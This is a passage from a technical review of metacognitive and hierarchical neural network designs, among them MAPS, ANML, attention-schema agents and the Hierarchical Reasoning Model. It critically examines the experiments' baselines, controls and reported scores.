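If the average reward was 0.2 and the agent scores a point, the new average is 0.56. The reward of 1 is above that, so the correct bet is high. If the next reward is 0, the average falls to about 0.31 and the correct bet is low. When every reward is 0 or 1, the correct bet almost always shows only whether the agent has scored. A useful test for side effects would train the first network to predict rewards directly, without a comparator or betting units.

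The grammar result is harder to explain. According to the paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, the researchers stopped training errors from passing through the second network while the first one learned the grammar. The equations include no other route by which the bets could affect the first network, so the bets could not have improved it during this stage. The 3-point gain may have come from the earlier pretraining or some other difference in procedure.

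In the thesis's equations for the game-playing agent, the cascade's first step sets the hidden units to their full activation, and each later step averages that activation with an identical value. Fifty steps would then give the same result as one. Extra steps alone also changed nothing in Predify. Either the program does something that the equations omit, or the cascade's gains in the games are partly chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the results in the blindsight and grammar tasks, which had hundreds of runs. If activation starts at zero in those tasks, the cascade also scales it down to about 64% of its full strength. Comparing the cascade with a network scaled down in one step would take little compute.

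### Size, computing time and a stronger baseline

The second network adds only about 1.6% to the game agent's parameters, too little to matter much. Computing time is a larger concern. Vargas Mazuera reports that the second network alone made training about 7% slower, but with a cascade in both networks, training took more than 12 times as long as the plain agent's. In the same computing time, the plain agent could have played far more. In Seaquest, doubling its training from 500,000 to a million steps raised its score from 0.5 to 1.2. The full system still averaged 6.2 after a million steps, so it learned more from each step of play, but the comparison does not show that it learned more per hour of computing.

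The thesis also compares MAPS with an actor-critic agent, a standard design in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. Vargas Mazuera uses the name MAPS for the version with a cascade only in the first network, while the earlier paper uses it for the version with a cascade in both. After a million steps, the actor-critic agent scored higher than MAPS in Space Invaders (59.3 to 26.8) and Breakout (11.7 to 8.1). MAPS did better in the other three games, including Freeway, where the actor-critic agent barely scored.

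The thesis nevertheless describes MAPS as superior in every game, because it compares the two by their T-scores. A T-score divides an agent's lead over the plain agent by the variation between runs, so an agent with a much larger but more variable lead can have a lower T-score.

The second network alone produced no significant gain in any of four games with several learning agents. In Commons Harvest Partnership, only the combination of second network and cascade raised rewards, from 29.2 to 34.5. In Territory Inside Out, the same combination lowered them from 57.9 to 48.5. Earlier, longer runs of Territory Inside Out had shown an advantage for the second network, so the result in that game may depend on the length of training.

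Vargas Mazuera also tested whether an agent could learn one game after another without forgetting the earlier ones. A frozen copy of the agent from the previous game, called the teacher, discouraged large changes to the weights and hidden activations. After learning one more game, agents with a second network kept an average of 45% of their score in the first game, but this varied widely between runs. After two or more new games, they had lost most of what they had learned. The teacher regulates learning more directly than the bets do, and other researchers have built higher modules specifically to do this.

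### The metacognitive loop: noticing that the world has changed

In 2006, Anderson, Oates, Chong and Perlis described the metacognitive loop, a higher module that watches for violated expectations. It monitored a simple reinforcement learner, such as a Q-learner, that moved around a small grid and collected rewards. After the learner settled on a good route, the researchers changed the rewards.

An ordinary Q-learner adapts slowly to such a change. It has learned high values for the old route and seldom tries another, so it must unlearn those values one small update at a time. The metacognitive loop records what normally happens, such as how much reward arrives and how long it takes. Suppose a learner usually reaches a reward of 10 every 15 steps. If several trips in a row take 40 steps or end in a penalty, the loop registers a violation. The simplest response is to discard the learned values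 and start again. A milder one is to explore more for a while, which preserves knowledge that may still be useful.

Restarting is a good response to a large change but wasteful after a small one, so the module needs to estimate how serious the violation is. A learner that explored more at fixed intervals, like the warehouse timer, would be a good comparison. Vargas Mazuera summarises the loop's benefits as fewer redundant trials and faster learning.

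Here the higher module is a set of rules written by people, not a neural network. That limits it to the kinds of failure its designers anticipated, but it also makes the system easier to direct, because a person can read the expectations, change how many violations trigger a response, or rule out a restart. The second network in MAPS has no comparable settings.

### ANML: gating activations to prevent forgetting

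Neural networks that learn tasks in sequence tend to overwrite earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. ANML, which Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Learning to Continually Learn*, addresses it with a second network that gates the first. Both networks receive the same image. The second outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each of the first network's late activations, and the system multiplies the two:

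gated activation = activation × gate

With activations of (2.0, 1.5, 0.8) and gates of (1, 0.1, 0), the final layer receives (2.0, 0.15, 0). The gates change the answer and also limit what the final layer learns. The update to a weight in that layer is proportional to the activation it receives, so for this image the third unit's weights do not change and the second unit's change only a little, which protects the knowledge stored in them.

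The researchers used meta-learning (learning how to learn), training both networks through many simulated rounds of sequential learning. The system could then learn 600 new classes of handwritten characters one after another without losing most of the earlier ones. The second network reads only the image, so it regulates the first network without monitoring it.

The training procedure also repeatedly reset weights in the last layer, which might explain some of the benefit. The resets forced the earlier layers to produce features from which a fresh last layer could learn quickly. Frati and colleagues, an overlapping team, studied the resets separately in *Reset It and Forget It* (2023). They found that resetting combined with sequential training often matched the best meta-learning methods without the heavy computation that meta-learning requires.

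Good continual learning therefore does not always require the full procedure, and much of ANML's success may have come from how the researchers trained it. Resetting is a plausible alternative explanation for that success, though the gate may still have contributed. To measure the gate's contribution, researchers would need to apply the same resets to otherwise matched networks with and without a gate.

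### A controller that rewrites a maze network

In *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (Manir and Oates, 2025), the higher module is a trained network that directly changes the lower module's weights, unlike in the metacognitive loop, which Oates also worked on.

The lower module is a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring cells of a 10 × 10 maze. It labels each cell as on or off the shortest path between opposite corners. The controller reads these labels and all of the lower module's weights, and outputs a change to every weight:

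new weights = old weights + controller(outputs, old weights)

Training adjusts the controller to reduce the errors that the lower module makes with its new weights. If the controller always starts from the same trained network, the old weights never vary, so the controller can identify the maze only from the outputs.

Manir and Oates trained the lower module on open grids and then removed connections at random to create unfamiliar mazes. On three new mazes, the module labelled 61% of cells correctly without the controller and 93.6% with it. The 61% is a weak baseline, because labelling every cell "off the path" would probably have scored higher. A shortest path across an open 10 × 10 grid covers 19 cells, so that rule would be right for 81% of cells, and somewhat fewer in mazes where detours lengthen the path.

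The two versions also differed in their training, since the controller had practised on altered mazes with known solutions and the unadapted network had seen only open grids. Training the lower module directly on those altered mazes would be a natural way to test whether the extra training explains the gain. The 93.6% figure shows that the combined system can handle new mazes of this type, but the comparison with 61% cannot show how much of that ability depends on having two levels.

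Manir and Oates also argue that this kind of learning encourages the lower module to form an internal map. Cells that were close together in the maze produced similar activations in the module's first layer. But the module's input includes each cell's coordinates, so some resemblance to a map is expected. The activations they plotted also came from the network trained on the original maze, before the controller had changed any weights.

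## Agents that model and control their own attention

The second networks in MAPS and its predecessors estimated whether an answer was right. Other researchers have given agents a model of their own attention, which tracks the part of the input the agents are processing most closely. The agents can use this information to direct their attention.

The idea comes from attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and colleagues have developed since 2011. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) describe attention as a competition between signals for the brain's limited computing resources. A sudden noise can draw attention automatically, but people can also choose to concentrate on one voice in a crowded room. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain controls attention better because it has a simplified model of attention, the attention schema. They compare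 this to the body schema, a simplified model of the body that helps the brain control movement.

The theory also makes a separate claim, that the schema explains why people believe they have subjective experiences. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that a model of attention could help with control without explaining people's reports of awareness. The experiments with artificial agents test only whether the model is useful.

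### The good-controller argument

Engineers have long held that a good controller needs a model of what it controls. The best-known statement of this principle is Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

Suppose a controller has to move a spotlight onto an object in column 7 of a grid. It should move the spotlight right from column 5 but left from column 9, so the object's location alone isn't enough to choose a direction. The controller also needs a record of where the spotlight is now, which is the descriptive part of an attention schema, and a prediction of how each command will move it, which is the predictive part.

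The argument shows that a controller needs this information, but not that it needs a separate module to hold the information. A network might store it in its ordinary weights and activations, or compute it from each input. Experiments are needed to determine whether an explicit schema helps.

### A ball, a paddle and a window of attention

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained an agent to catch a falling ball on a 10 × 10 grid by moving a paddle along the bottom row. The ball took ten steps to fall, and a bend in its path made its landing point hard to predict. At every step, the pixels around the ball turned black or grey at random, which almost hid it. The agent had a 3 × 3 window of attention that removed all noise inside it. The window started on the ball, and the agent also had to keep it there by moving it one pixel at a time.

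The schema was a second 10 × 10 grid that showed where the window was. It contained no information about the ball. The agent's network, which had three layers of 200 units, received both grids and a record of all the earlier steps in the game.

The agent gained half a point for each step with the ball inside the window and lost half a point for each step without it, so perfect tracking over the ten steps earned 5 points. It gained 2 points for catching the ball and lost 2 points for missing it. After 150,000 training games, agents with the schema averaged about 3.5 points for tracking and 0.8 for catching, so they kept the ball in the window for an average of 8.5 steps and caught it 70% of the time.

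Wilterson and Graziano then removed the schema in two ways. When they blanked the second grid in a trained agent, its scores fell sharply. This could mean only that the agent had learned to rely on the grid, as the warehouse cart's driver relied on its supervisor, so they also trained agents without the schema from the start. These agents averaged only about 0.4 points for tracking, or 5.4 steps out of ten.

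The agents without a schema could have found the window, because it was the only reliably clean patch in a noisy image. But about 2% of noisy 3 × 3 patches (10 of the 512 possible patterns) have no more than one black pixel, so with 64 possible positions for the window, false matches would be common. The agent would have to rule them out by comparing successive images. Wilterson and Graziano accept that it might have learned to do this with a larger network or longer training.

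The schema in this experiment was an extra input rather than a second network, and its information was always correct. It resembles the joint positions that a robot's motor policy receives. The result shows that such an input can make learning much easier, but the agent did not have to build the descriptive part of the model itself. A useful comparison would be an agent that remembered its own moves as well as past images, since it could calculate much of the window's position from them.

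### Learning the schema instead of building it in

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent could learn a schema. They kept the second grid but let the agent move the square in it independently of the window. The square started in the window's position, and the agent received no reward for keeping the two together. The table shows average scores at the original noise level. The maximum tracking score in this version was 4.

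| Version | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Trained agent, square now moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent did as well with a square it controlled as with a built-in schema. Its square did not match the window exactly. Another network, trained to guess which of 64 positions the window was in, was right 61% of the time from the square alone. Chance was 1.6%, but a square that moved at random still allowed 40%, probably because it began in the right place and moved down at the same speed as the window. The image alone gave 60%, and the image and square together gave 81%, so the square provided information that the agent could combine with what it saw.

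The schema's value depended on the amount of noise. Randomising the square did the most harm when each pixel outside the window had a 50% chance of turning black. With no noise, the ball is visible everywhere, and when noise turns all of those pixels black, the window is obvious. An agent seems to benefit from a schema mainly when it can't easily tell from its input where it is attending. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

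The square may have helped partly by serving as a memory. To save computation, the researchers had removed the record of earlier steps, and the agent could use the square's position to carry information forward. They note that a larger or recurrent network might depend less on the square. It is also unclear whether the square followed the window or the ball. The tracking score implies that the ball was inside the window on about 97% of steps, so a square that followed the ball would also have shown where the window was.

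### Five ways to connect attention and its model

A transformer attends by scoring the parts of its input and mixing them according to those scores, as BRIMs do, rather than by moving a window. A schema for this kind of attention can predict the resulting mixture or alter the scores.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, compared five designs in games that required several agents to cooperate:

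1. Attention works alone, with no second module.
2. A recurrent module processes the input, and attention selects from its output.
3. Attention selects from the input, and a recurrent module processes the selection.
4. Attention and a recurrent module work in parallel.
5. A recurrent module learns to predict the output of attention, and also switches individual attention scores on or off.

Only the fifth design has an attention schema in the theory's sense. Its module monitors and regulates attention while the agent acts. The second, third and fourth designs are useful comparisons because they also have a recurrent module, which gives them the same kind of memory.

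In one game, agents tried to keep randomly moving ghosts out of view, and in the other they cleaned a maze together. The fifth design did best in the ghost game over ten training runs, in both familiar and changed conditions, and the researchers report a similar result for the maze. But they describe the results as preliminary and the advantages as "marginal".

They also tried variants of the fifth design. In one, a side-effect test, the module predicted attention but could not influence it. In others, the module switched parts of the attention output or the possible actions on and off instead of the attention scores. The best results came from the original and a variant that gave the policy the predicted attention output instead of the real one. The prediction-only variant was not among the best, which is some evidence that the schema did more than improve training, though not strong evidence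 because the differences were so small.

Attention schema theory also predicts that agents with a schema will be better at working out what others are attending to. Liu and colleagues measured only how well their agents performed together, and left testing this explanation for later work.

### Reading another network's attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the prediction more directly, using an adapted version of Liu and colleagues' fifth design. Their experiment had three steps:

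1. A "sender" network learned to sort images into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks.
2. The researchers recorded its attention scores for each image and made a scrambled copy of each record.
3. A "receiver" network, which had learned to sort different images, practised telling the real records from the scrambled ones. The researchers froze all of its weights except those in its final part.

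Only some senders and receivers had a schema. The table shows the receivers' accuracy in per cent, with each figure averaged over 27 measurements. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| Sender without schema | 54.6 | 52.8 |

On average, giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by 22 points, while giving the receiver one raised it by 6. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after removing the effects of the other factors, was 0.57 for the sender's schema and 0.09 for the receiver's. The receiver's schema helped by about 10 points when the sender also had one, but by less than 2 otherwise.

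The schema therefore seems to have made a network's attention much easier to read and slightly improved that network's ability to read other networks' attention. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network learns to make its attention more regular when it has to predict that attention.

The result may have a simpler explanation. In the networks with a schema, the scores were recorded after the module's on–off switches had set some of them to zero, and the pattern of zeros may have made a real record easier to distinguish from a scrambled one. Recording the scores before this step, or adding similar switches to a network that doesn't predict its attention, would help to separate the two explanations. The result also doesn't show that people would find the attention easier to interpret, because the test used another network trained on many examples.

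Farrell and colleagues checked whether the schema helped merely by making the networks more complex. They retrained the same kinds of network on a second image-sorting task instead of the attention task. Networks with and without a schema did about equally well (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, p = 0.46). They also found no significant difference on the original images (p = 0.73). These results suggest that the schema did not make the networks better learners in general, but the retraining test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed, so it can't rule out a modest general benefit.

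### Painting a picture together

In a third experiment, two networks coloured in the same image. On each turn, both chose pixels at the same time. They could see what each had painted before, but not what the other was about to paint. The team's reward was

reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

If the two networks painted 100 new pixels without overlapping, they would earn 50 points. With ten overlapping pixels, they would earn only 2.8. The scoring therefore strongly rewarded each network for predicting the other's choice.

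Teams in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, about 16% more than the 1.76 earned by teams without a schema. Mixed teams earned 1.91. Overlap fell by a smaller percentage, from 57.8 pixels in teams without a schema to 54.5 in teams where both networks had one.

In the mixed teams, the network with a schema learned to paint few pixels, while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the schema made a network easier for its partner to predict. But a network that paints little is also easier to avoid, so its partner could paint more without predicting it any better. The control for complexity was run only on sorting images. Testing a team with a different kind of additional module would show whether modelling attention in particular helped with painting.

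### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, looked for a more general reason why self-models might help. In their introduction, they describe an attention schema as greatly improving cooperation in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a stronger claim than Liu and colleagues made. Their own experiments did not involve attention or cooperation. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict some of their own activations as an auxiliary task, an extra objective alongside the main one. The training loss was

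loss = w₁ × classification error + w₂ × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²

Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 1, and the network predicts 1.5 and 1.2. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.145. Training can reduce this average by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. The researchers expected the second effect to make the network simpler.

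One of their two measures of simplicity was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. A low standard deviation usually means that many weights are close to zero and have little effect.

The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters effectively matter near a trained solution. It describes how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as the loss cutoff is lowered. If the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, then λ is the RLCT.

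For example, suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect, so these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ falls to ½. The RLCT of a real network is too hard to calculate exactly, so the researchers estimated it by taking many small random steps away from the trained weights.

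The researchers trained each type of network ten times on handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. Self-prediction narrowed the spread of weights and lowered the RLCT in all three cases, and emphasizing it more usually lowered the RLCT further. The exceptions were small networks trained on digits with a heavy emphasis on self-prediction, which failed to learn the main task properly and gave unreliable RLCT estimates.

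Simpler networks were not generally more accurate. Self-prediction slightly improved accuracy on film reviews but not on photographs. On digits, it made little difference except in the small networks that failed.

The networks may have become simpler without learning a meaningful self-model. A network could reduce its prediction error by always predicting zero and making its activations smaller. For example, halving activations of 2 and 1 would cut the average squared error from 2.5 to 0.625 without any improvement in prediction. The weights in the final layer became smaller, which counts against this explanation because smaller activations would normally need larger weights to produce the same output. However, the outputs might also have become less extreme, which would allow both to shrink. Comparing these networks with others trained with a direct penalty on large activations would show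 whether prediction adds anything.

Whatever the cause, the effect is regularisation, which means pressure during training towards simpler solutions. The network does not regulate itself, because it never uses its self-predictions to change what it does, and Premakumar and colleagues removed the prediction outputs before measuring complexity. The designs of Liu and colleagues and of Farrell and colleagues combine regularisation with regulation. Learning to predict attention shapes the network during training, and the switches alter attention while it runs. Farrell and colleagues did not test these separately, so either could explain why schemas made attention easier to read.

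### A larger test in vision transformers

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, tested a schema on a wider range of tasks. Their module works inside a transformer's attention calculation:

1. The transformer calculates attention scores between patches of an image.
2. The module compresses the scores and replaces the result with the closest entries in a learned "codebook" of typical patterns.
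3. It reconstructs the scores from those entries.
4. The transformer adds the reconstruction to the original scores and uses the sum to direct its attention.

The training loss includes a small penalty for inaccurate reconstruction. The researchers widened the layers of the baseline transformers to give both versions almost the same number of parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the results. They trained both from scratch, usually three times. The version with the module learned faster and was more accurate in every standard image-classification experiment.

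In another set of tests, a label indicated which of several tasks the network should perform. The baseline received the label with the image, while the module could also receive it during reconstruction. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Baseline | Module, label with image | Module, label in reconstruction | Module, label in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions about triangles | 78.7 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
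| Questions about coloured shapes | 63.2 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| Two questions about digits | 96.8 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Photographs and house numbers | 85.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| Eight eye conditions | 83.4 | 83.5 | 75.6 | 79.3 |

The module made a large difference on the triangles. On the other tasks, the version that received the label in the same place as the baseline gained less than 4 points. The best place for the label varied, and a poor choice lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points on the eye images. Picking the best of three versions after seeing the results makes the module look more dependable than it was.

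The module also helped in some unfamiliar conditions. After training on polygons with three, four or eight corners, it did better than the baseline on polygons with five, six or seven corners and a noisier background. It improved accuracy on corrupted versions of one set of photographs, but only slightly on another. It helped on all four datasets against adversarial attacks that refined the image repeatedly. Against a simpler one-step attack, it did worse than the baseline on one dataset at every attack strength and on two others when the attack was strong.

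Saxena and colleagues also added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Average scores rose on all six language tasks, mostly by less than one percentage point. But by their description, the baseline's last layer started from random weights, while the version with the module kept its pretrained weights in every layer. That difference could explain gains of this size. For one task, they report a p-value of 0.0001 for an improvement of 0.7 points over five runs. The baseline's scores alone varied by about 1 point, which is too much variation for so small a p-value.

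The image results are the best evidence here that a module acting on attention can improve performance at a fixed number of parameters, but they do not show that the module has to model attention. The improvement could instead come from forcing the scores through a limited codebook, which might make them less sensitive to noise, or from the computational steps the module adds. Removing the reconstruction penalty while keeping the codebook would test the first explanation, and using an equally deep module without a codebook would test the second.

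### Acting on a self-model

A more direct way to isolate the value of a self-model is to keep the model and vary only whether the system uses it. Tomaszewski (2026) did this in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* with an artificial system of 24 components. The system disabled or replaced some of its components, observed how its performance changed, and learned to predict the effects of changes it had not tried. Its average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 when it ran more of these experiments on pairs of components.

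The system then had to choose how to rearrange its components. Its normalised regret (its loss compared with the best choice) was 0.383 when it ignored its predictions and chose at random, and 0.261 when it used them. It had the same self-model and history of experiments in both conditions, so the difference came from acting on the predictions.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. A simpler policy that used the recorded results directly, without a learned self-model, did about as well, with no significant difference. Tomaszewski also tested whether the approach could choose repairs that made a standard image classifier more robust. The self-model could predict the value of untried repairs, but choosing repairs this way worked no better than using the same budget to test them directly. Dropout, which needs no self-model, produced a substantially more robust network than either method.

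## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: a slow module coupled to a fast one

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) gives its higher module a bigger role than an attention schema, which acts on one part of a network's processing. HRM's higher module is meant to plan slowly while a fast lower module works out the details. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the model in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. It has only 27 million parameters and solves Sudokus, mazes and the coloured grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It does all of its intermediate work in its activations, unlike a language model that reasons in words.

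The reported scores were far above those of much larger language models, and several groups took the design apart to find out why.

### Two states that update at different speeds

The two modules are small transformers with four layers each and the same architecture. Each keeps its own state, called z_L for the fast module and z_H for the slow one. A state contains 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. At each step i, the fast module computes

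z_L(i) = f_L(z_L(i − 1), z_H(i − 1), x)

where x is the encoded puzzle. After every T fast steps, the slow module updates once:

z_H(i) = f_H(z_H(i − 1), z_L(i))

Otherwise z_H does not change. T fast steps and one slow step make a cycle, and N cycles make a segment. In the released model both T and N are 2, so a segment has four fast updates and two slow ones. An output layer then computes every cell of the answer at once from z_H.

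The slow module monitors the fast one by taking its state, z_L, as input, and regulates it by passing back its own state, z_H. Because each module receives the other's state, the connections look rather like Nelson and Narens's example of two department chairmen, neither of whom is the meta level. The slow module differs from the fast one in that it updates less often, receives the puzzle only through the fast module, and produces the answer.

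Wang and colleagues used two speeds because a recurrent network that repeats one update tends to settle, after which further steps change little. In HRM, the fast state settles towards a point that depends on the slow state, z_H. When z_H changes, that point moves and the fast state starts changing again. Measurements of a trained HRM showed this pattern, with a burst of change in the fast state after each slow update.

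### The outer loop, the training shortcut and learned halting

In its outer refinement loop, HRM can run up to 16 segments on a puzzle, each starting from the states where the previous one ended. Sixteen segments contain 64 fast updates and 32 slow ones.

During training, the program compares the answer with the solution and adjusts the weights after every segment, a method called deep supervision. Error signals do not travel back into earlier segments. Within a segment, they pass only through the last slow update and the last fast one, which saves a lot of memory.

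The shortcut assumes that the state has settled. Suppose a state is a single number with the update z ← 0.5z + θ, where θ is a weight. It settles at 2θ, so raising θ by 1 raises the final state by 2. Looking only at the last update gives an effect of 1, which has the right sign but half the size. In general,

true effect = one-step effect / (1 − J)

where J measures how strongly each new state depends on the old one (0.5 here). For a full network, J is a matrix, and the shortcut keeps only the first term of the series I + J + J² + …. If the state never settles, the formula no longer applies.

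HRM also learns when to stop. After each segment, a small output head uses z_H to estimate the values of halting and continuing. The training target for halting is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The target for continuing is the larger of the two estimates after the next segment. The halting estimate resembles a second network's bet on a first network's answer, except that it can change how long the system runs.

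### One Sudoku, segment by segment

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, show a Sudoku with 23 clues. Its top row is 4 _ _ _ _ 1 _ _ 9, and the solution to that row is 4 6 2 3 8 1 5 7 9. HRM would process it as follows, with invented intermediate answers and halting values:

1. The input layer converts each of the 81 cells, blank or filled, into a vector.
2. The fast module updates z_L twice while z_H stays fixed. Its attention lets each cell draw on the others. The clues in the same row, column and box leave only 2, 6 and 7 for the second cell, and the module can begin to represent this.
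3. The slow module updates z_H from the result, and the cycle repeats.
4. The output layer reads z_H and produces a complete grid. The top row is 4 7 2 3 8 1 5 7 9, which has two 7s.
5. The halting value is 0.1 and the continuing value is 0.7, so another segment begins from the current states.
6. Some segments later, the second cell changes to 6 and the conflicts elsewhere disappear. The halting value rises to 0.9, above the continuing value, and the model stops.

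Wang and colleagues compared HRM's approach to a search that backtracks at dead ends, based on plots of its intermediate answers. But Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked the error on individual puzzles and found that it usually fell quickly, stayed flat for many segments, and then either dropped to zero almost at once or never reached it. Averaging over many puzzles makes the improvement look gradual.

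### Where the ARC-AGI score came from

Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM's reported score was 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, checked this in August 2025. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks that HRM's developers could not have trained on, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The 32% is impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize expected some drop from 41% because it had not matched the two sets for difficulty, but this drop was at the high end of what it expected.

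The analysts then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. With only one segment, the two models performed equally well.

Even the 5-point difference may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation. In each segment, information passes through 24 layers (six module updates of four layers each), three times as many as in one pass through an eight-layer transformer.

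The outer loop mattered much more. One refinement raised the score by 13 points over no refinement, and eight loops doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one. Similarly, training π0.5 on subtasks improved its actions even when it skipped the planning step.

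HRM also trained on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of every task. ARC Prize found that these copies were critical to its performance, though 300 per task worked nearly as well as the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used.

The model also solves each task from only the input grid and an identification code, without seeing example pairs. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code, so it trains on the example pairs of the tasks it will be tested on, but not on their test answers. Trained on those tasks alone, it still reached 31%, so most of the 41% did not depend on rules learned from other tasks. This HRM can't attempt a task whose code was absent from training, which severely limits generalisation. Its developers told ARC Prize that supplying examples directly had worked well on larger datasets of this kind, but that codes worked much better with so little data.

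### Removing the slow module

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tried a simpler version on Sudoku. They removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, leaving a single state and a single speed. This version did as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

They also found that the released code almost always ignored the learned halting signal at test time and ran every segment. Using the signal to stop early did not improve accuracy, which was highest when the model ran the maximum number of segments. Halting can still save computation, as Wang and colleagues had reported.

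Rodrigues and Kang trained four comparison networks of roughly HRM's size on Sudoku. Two were recurrent networks that repeatedly refined a single state, and their best versions solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles. A transformer that made one pass never solved more than 0.4%. The better recurrent network slightly outscored HRM, but this is weak evidence that it is the better design, because its 51.4% is the highest score among four saved versions tested on those same puzzles. The versions saved before and after it scored 34.4% and 32.6%. The safer conclusion is that repetition is essential for these puzzles and that a second module gives no clear advantage.

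The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, uses one network of about 7 million parameters for both the slow and the fast updates. It still updates at two speeds and keeps two states, which *RecRec* (2026) describes as an answer that the model decodes and a scratchpad that it never decodes. One version reached 87.4% on the Sudoku test where HRM scored about 55%. This shows that a strong solver needs no separate slow module, but it does not show that sharing weights is better, because Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed the training.

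### Raising Sudoku accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9%

The Sudoku-Extreme test uses puzzles so hard that a good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times on each. HRM reportedly reached near-perfect accuracy after training on 3.8 million puzzles. The version Ren and Liu studied was trained on altered copies of only 1,000 puzzles and solved 54.5% of the test puzzles.

Ren and Liu first gave HRM almost complete grids. It kept the right answer to these puzzles only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed with a single blank cell. Often it found the answer in an early segment and then changed it, because its state had not settled as the training shortcut assumes. Ren and Liu then added easier versions of the training puzzles, with some of the hidden digits revealed. This fixed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on the hard ones to 59.9%.

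On hard puzzles, the state often settled in the wrong place. Ren and Liu measured how wrong an answer was by counting repeated digits:

conflicts = sum over rows, columns, boxes and digits of max(0, count − 1)

The invented top row with two 7s adds 1 to this total. In the example they plotted, the number of conflicts rose slightly and then fell to zero on the way from a false resting point to the true solution. A process that tends to reduce conflicts could therefore get stuck at the false resting point. They concluded that HRM was "guessing" by settling at the first resting point it reached.

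If so, more guesses should help. They tried two ways to get them:

- Relabelling: they swapped the digits throughout a puzzle, for instance turning every 4 into a 7, solved the result and reversed the swap. Nine such versions raised accuracy from 54.5% to 73.2%.
- Bootstrapping: they ran ten versions of the model saved at different points in training, which raised it to 64.7%.

Both methods end with a vote that counts only the runs the halting signal stopped. The signal had failed to improve single runs, but here it helps select which runs to trust. Accuracy reached 96.9% with both methods and the easier training puzzles.

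None of these changes relies on the split between the two modules, and Ren and Liu treated a whole segment as a single function. Their result shows that the model could be improved a lot without changing the hierarchy, though this required solving each puzzle many times. It does not prove the hierarchy useless, because every run included it. Relabelling also requires knowing that the digits in a Sudoku are interchangeable, and many tasks have no such symmetry.

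### Which state carries the solution

Rodrigues and Kang studied how the two modules divide the work, which scores can't show, by altering the states of trained HRMs while the models ran. They either set a state to zero or replaced it with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. The table shows the change in percentage points. Without interference, the model got about 80% of Sudoku cells right and drew a valid path in about 93% of mazes.

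| Intervention | Sudoku: correct cells | Maze: valid paths |
|---|---|---|
| Slow state zeroed in every segment | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| Fast state zeroed in every segment | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Slow state zeroed in the last segment only | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Fast state zeroed in any one segment | at most −1.0 | at most −4.5 |
| Slow state swapped in the fifth segment | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| Fast state swapped in the fifth segment | −2.3 | −43.2 |

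In Sudoku, the slow state carries the developing solution. Swapping it with the slow state from another puzzle pushed the answer towards that puzzle's solution and even overwrote some of the clues. The fast state is closer to temporary working, since the model recovers almost completely from losing it once. The model still depends on it, because zeroing the fast state throughout did as much harm as zeroing the slow one.

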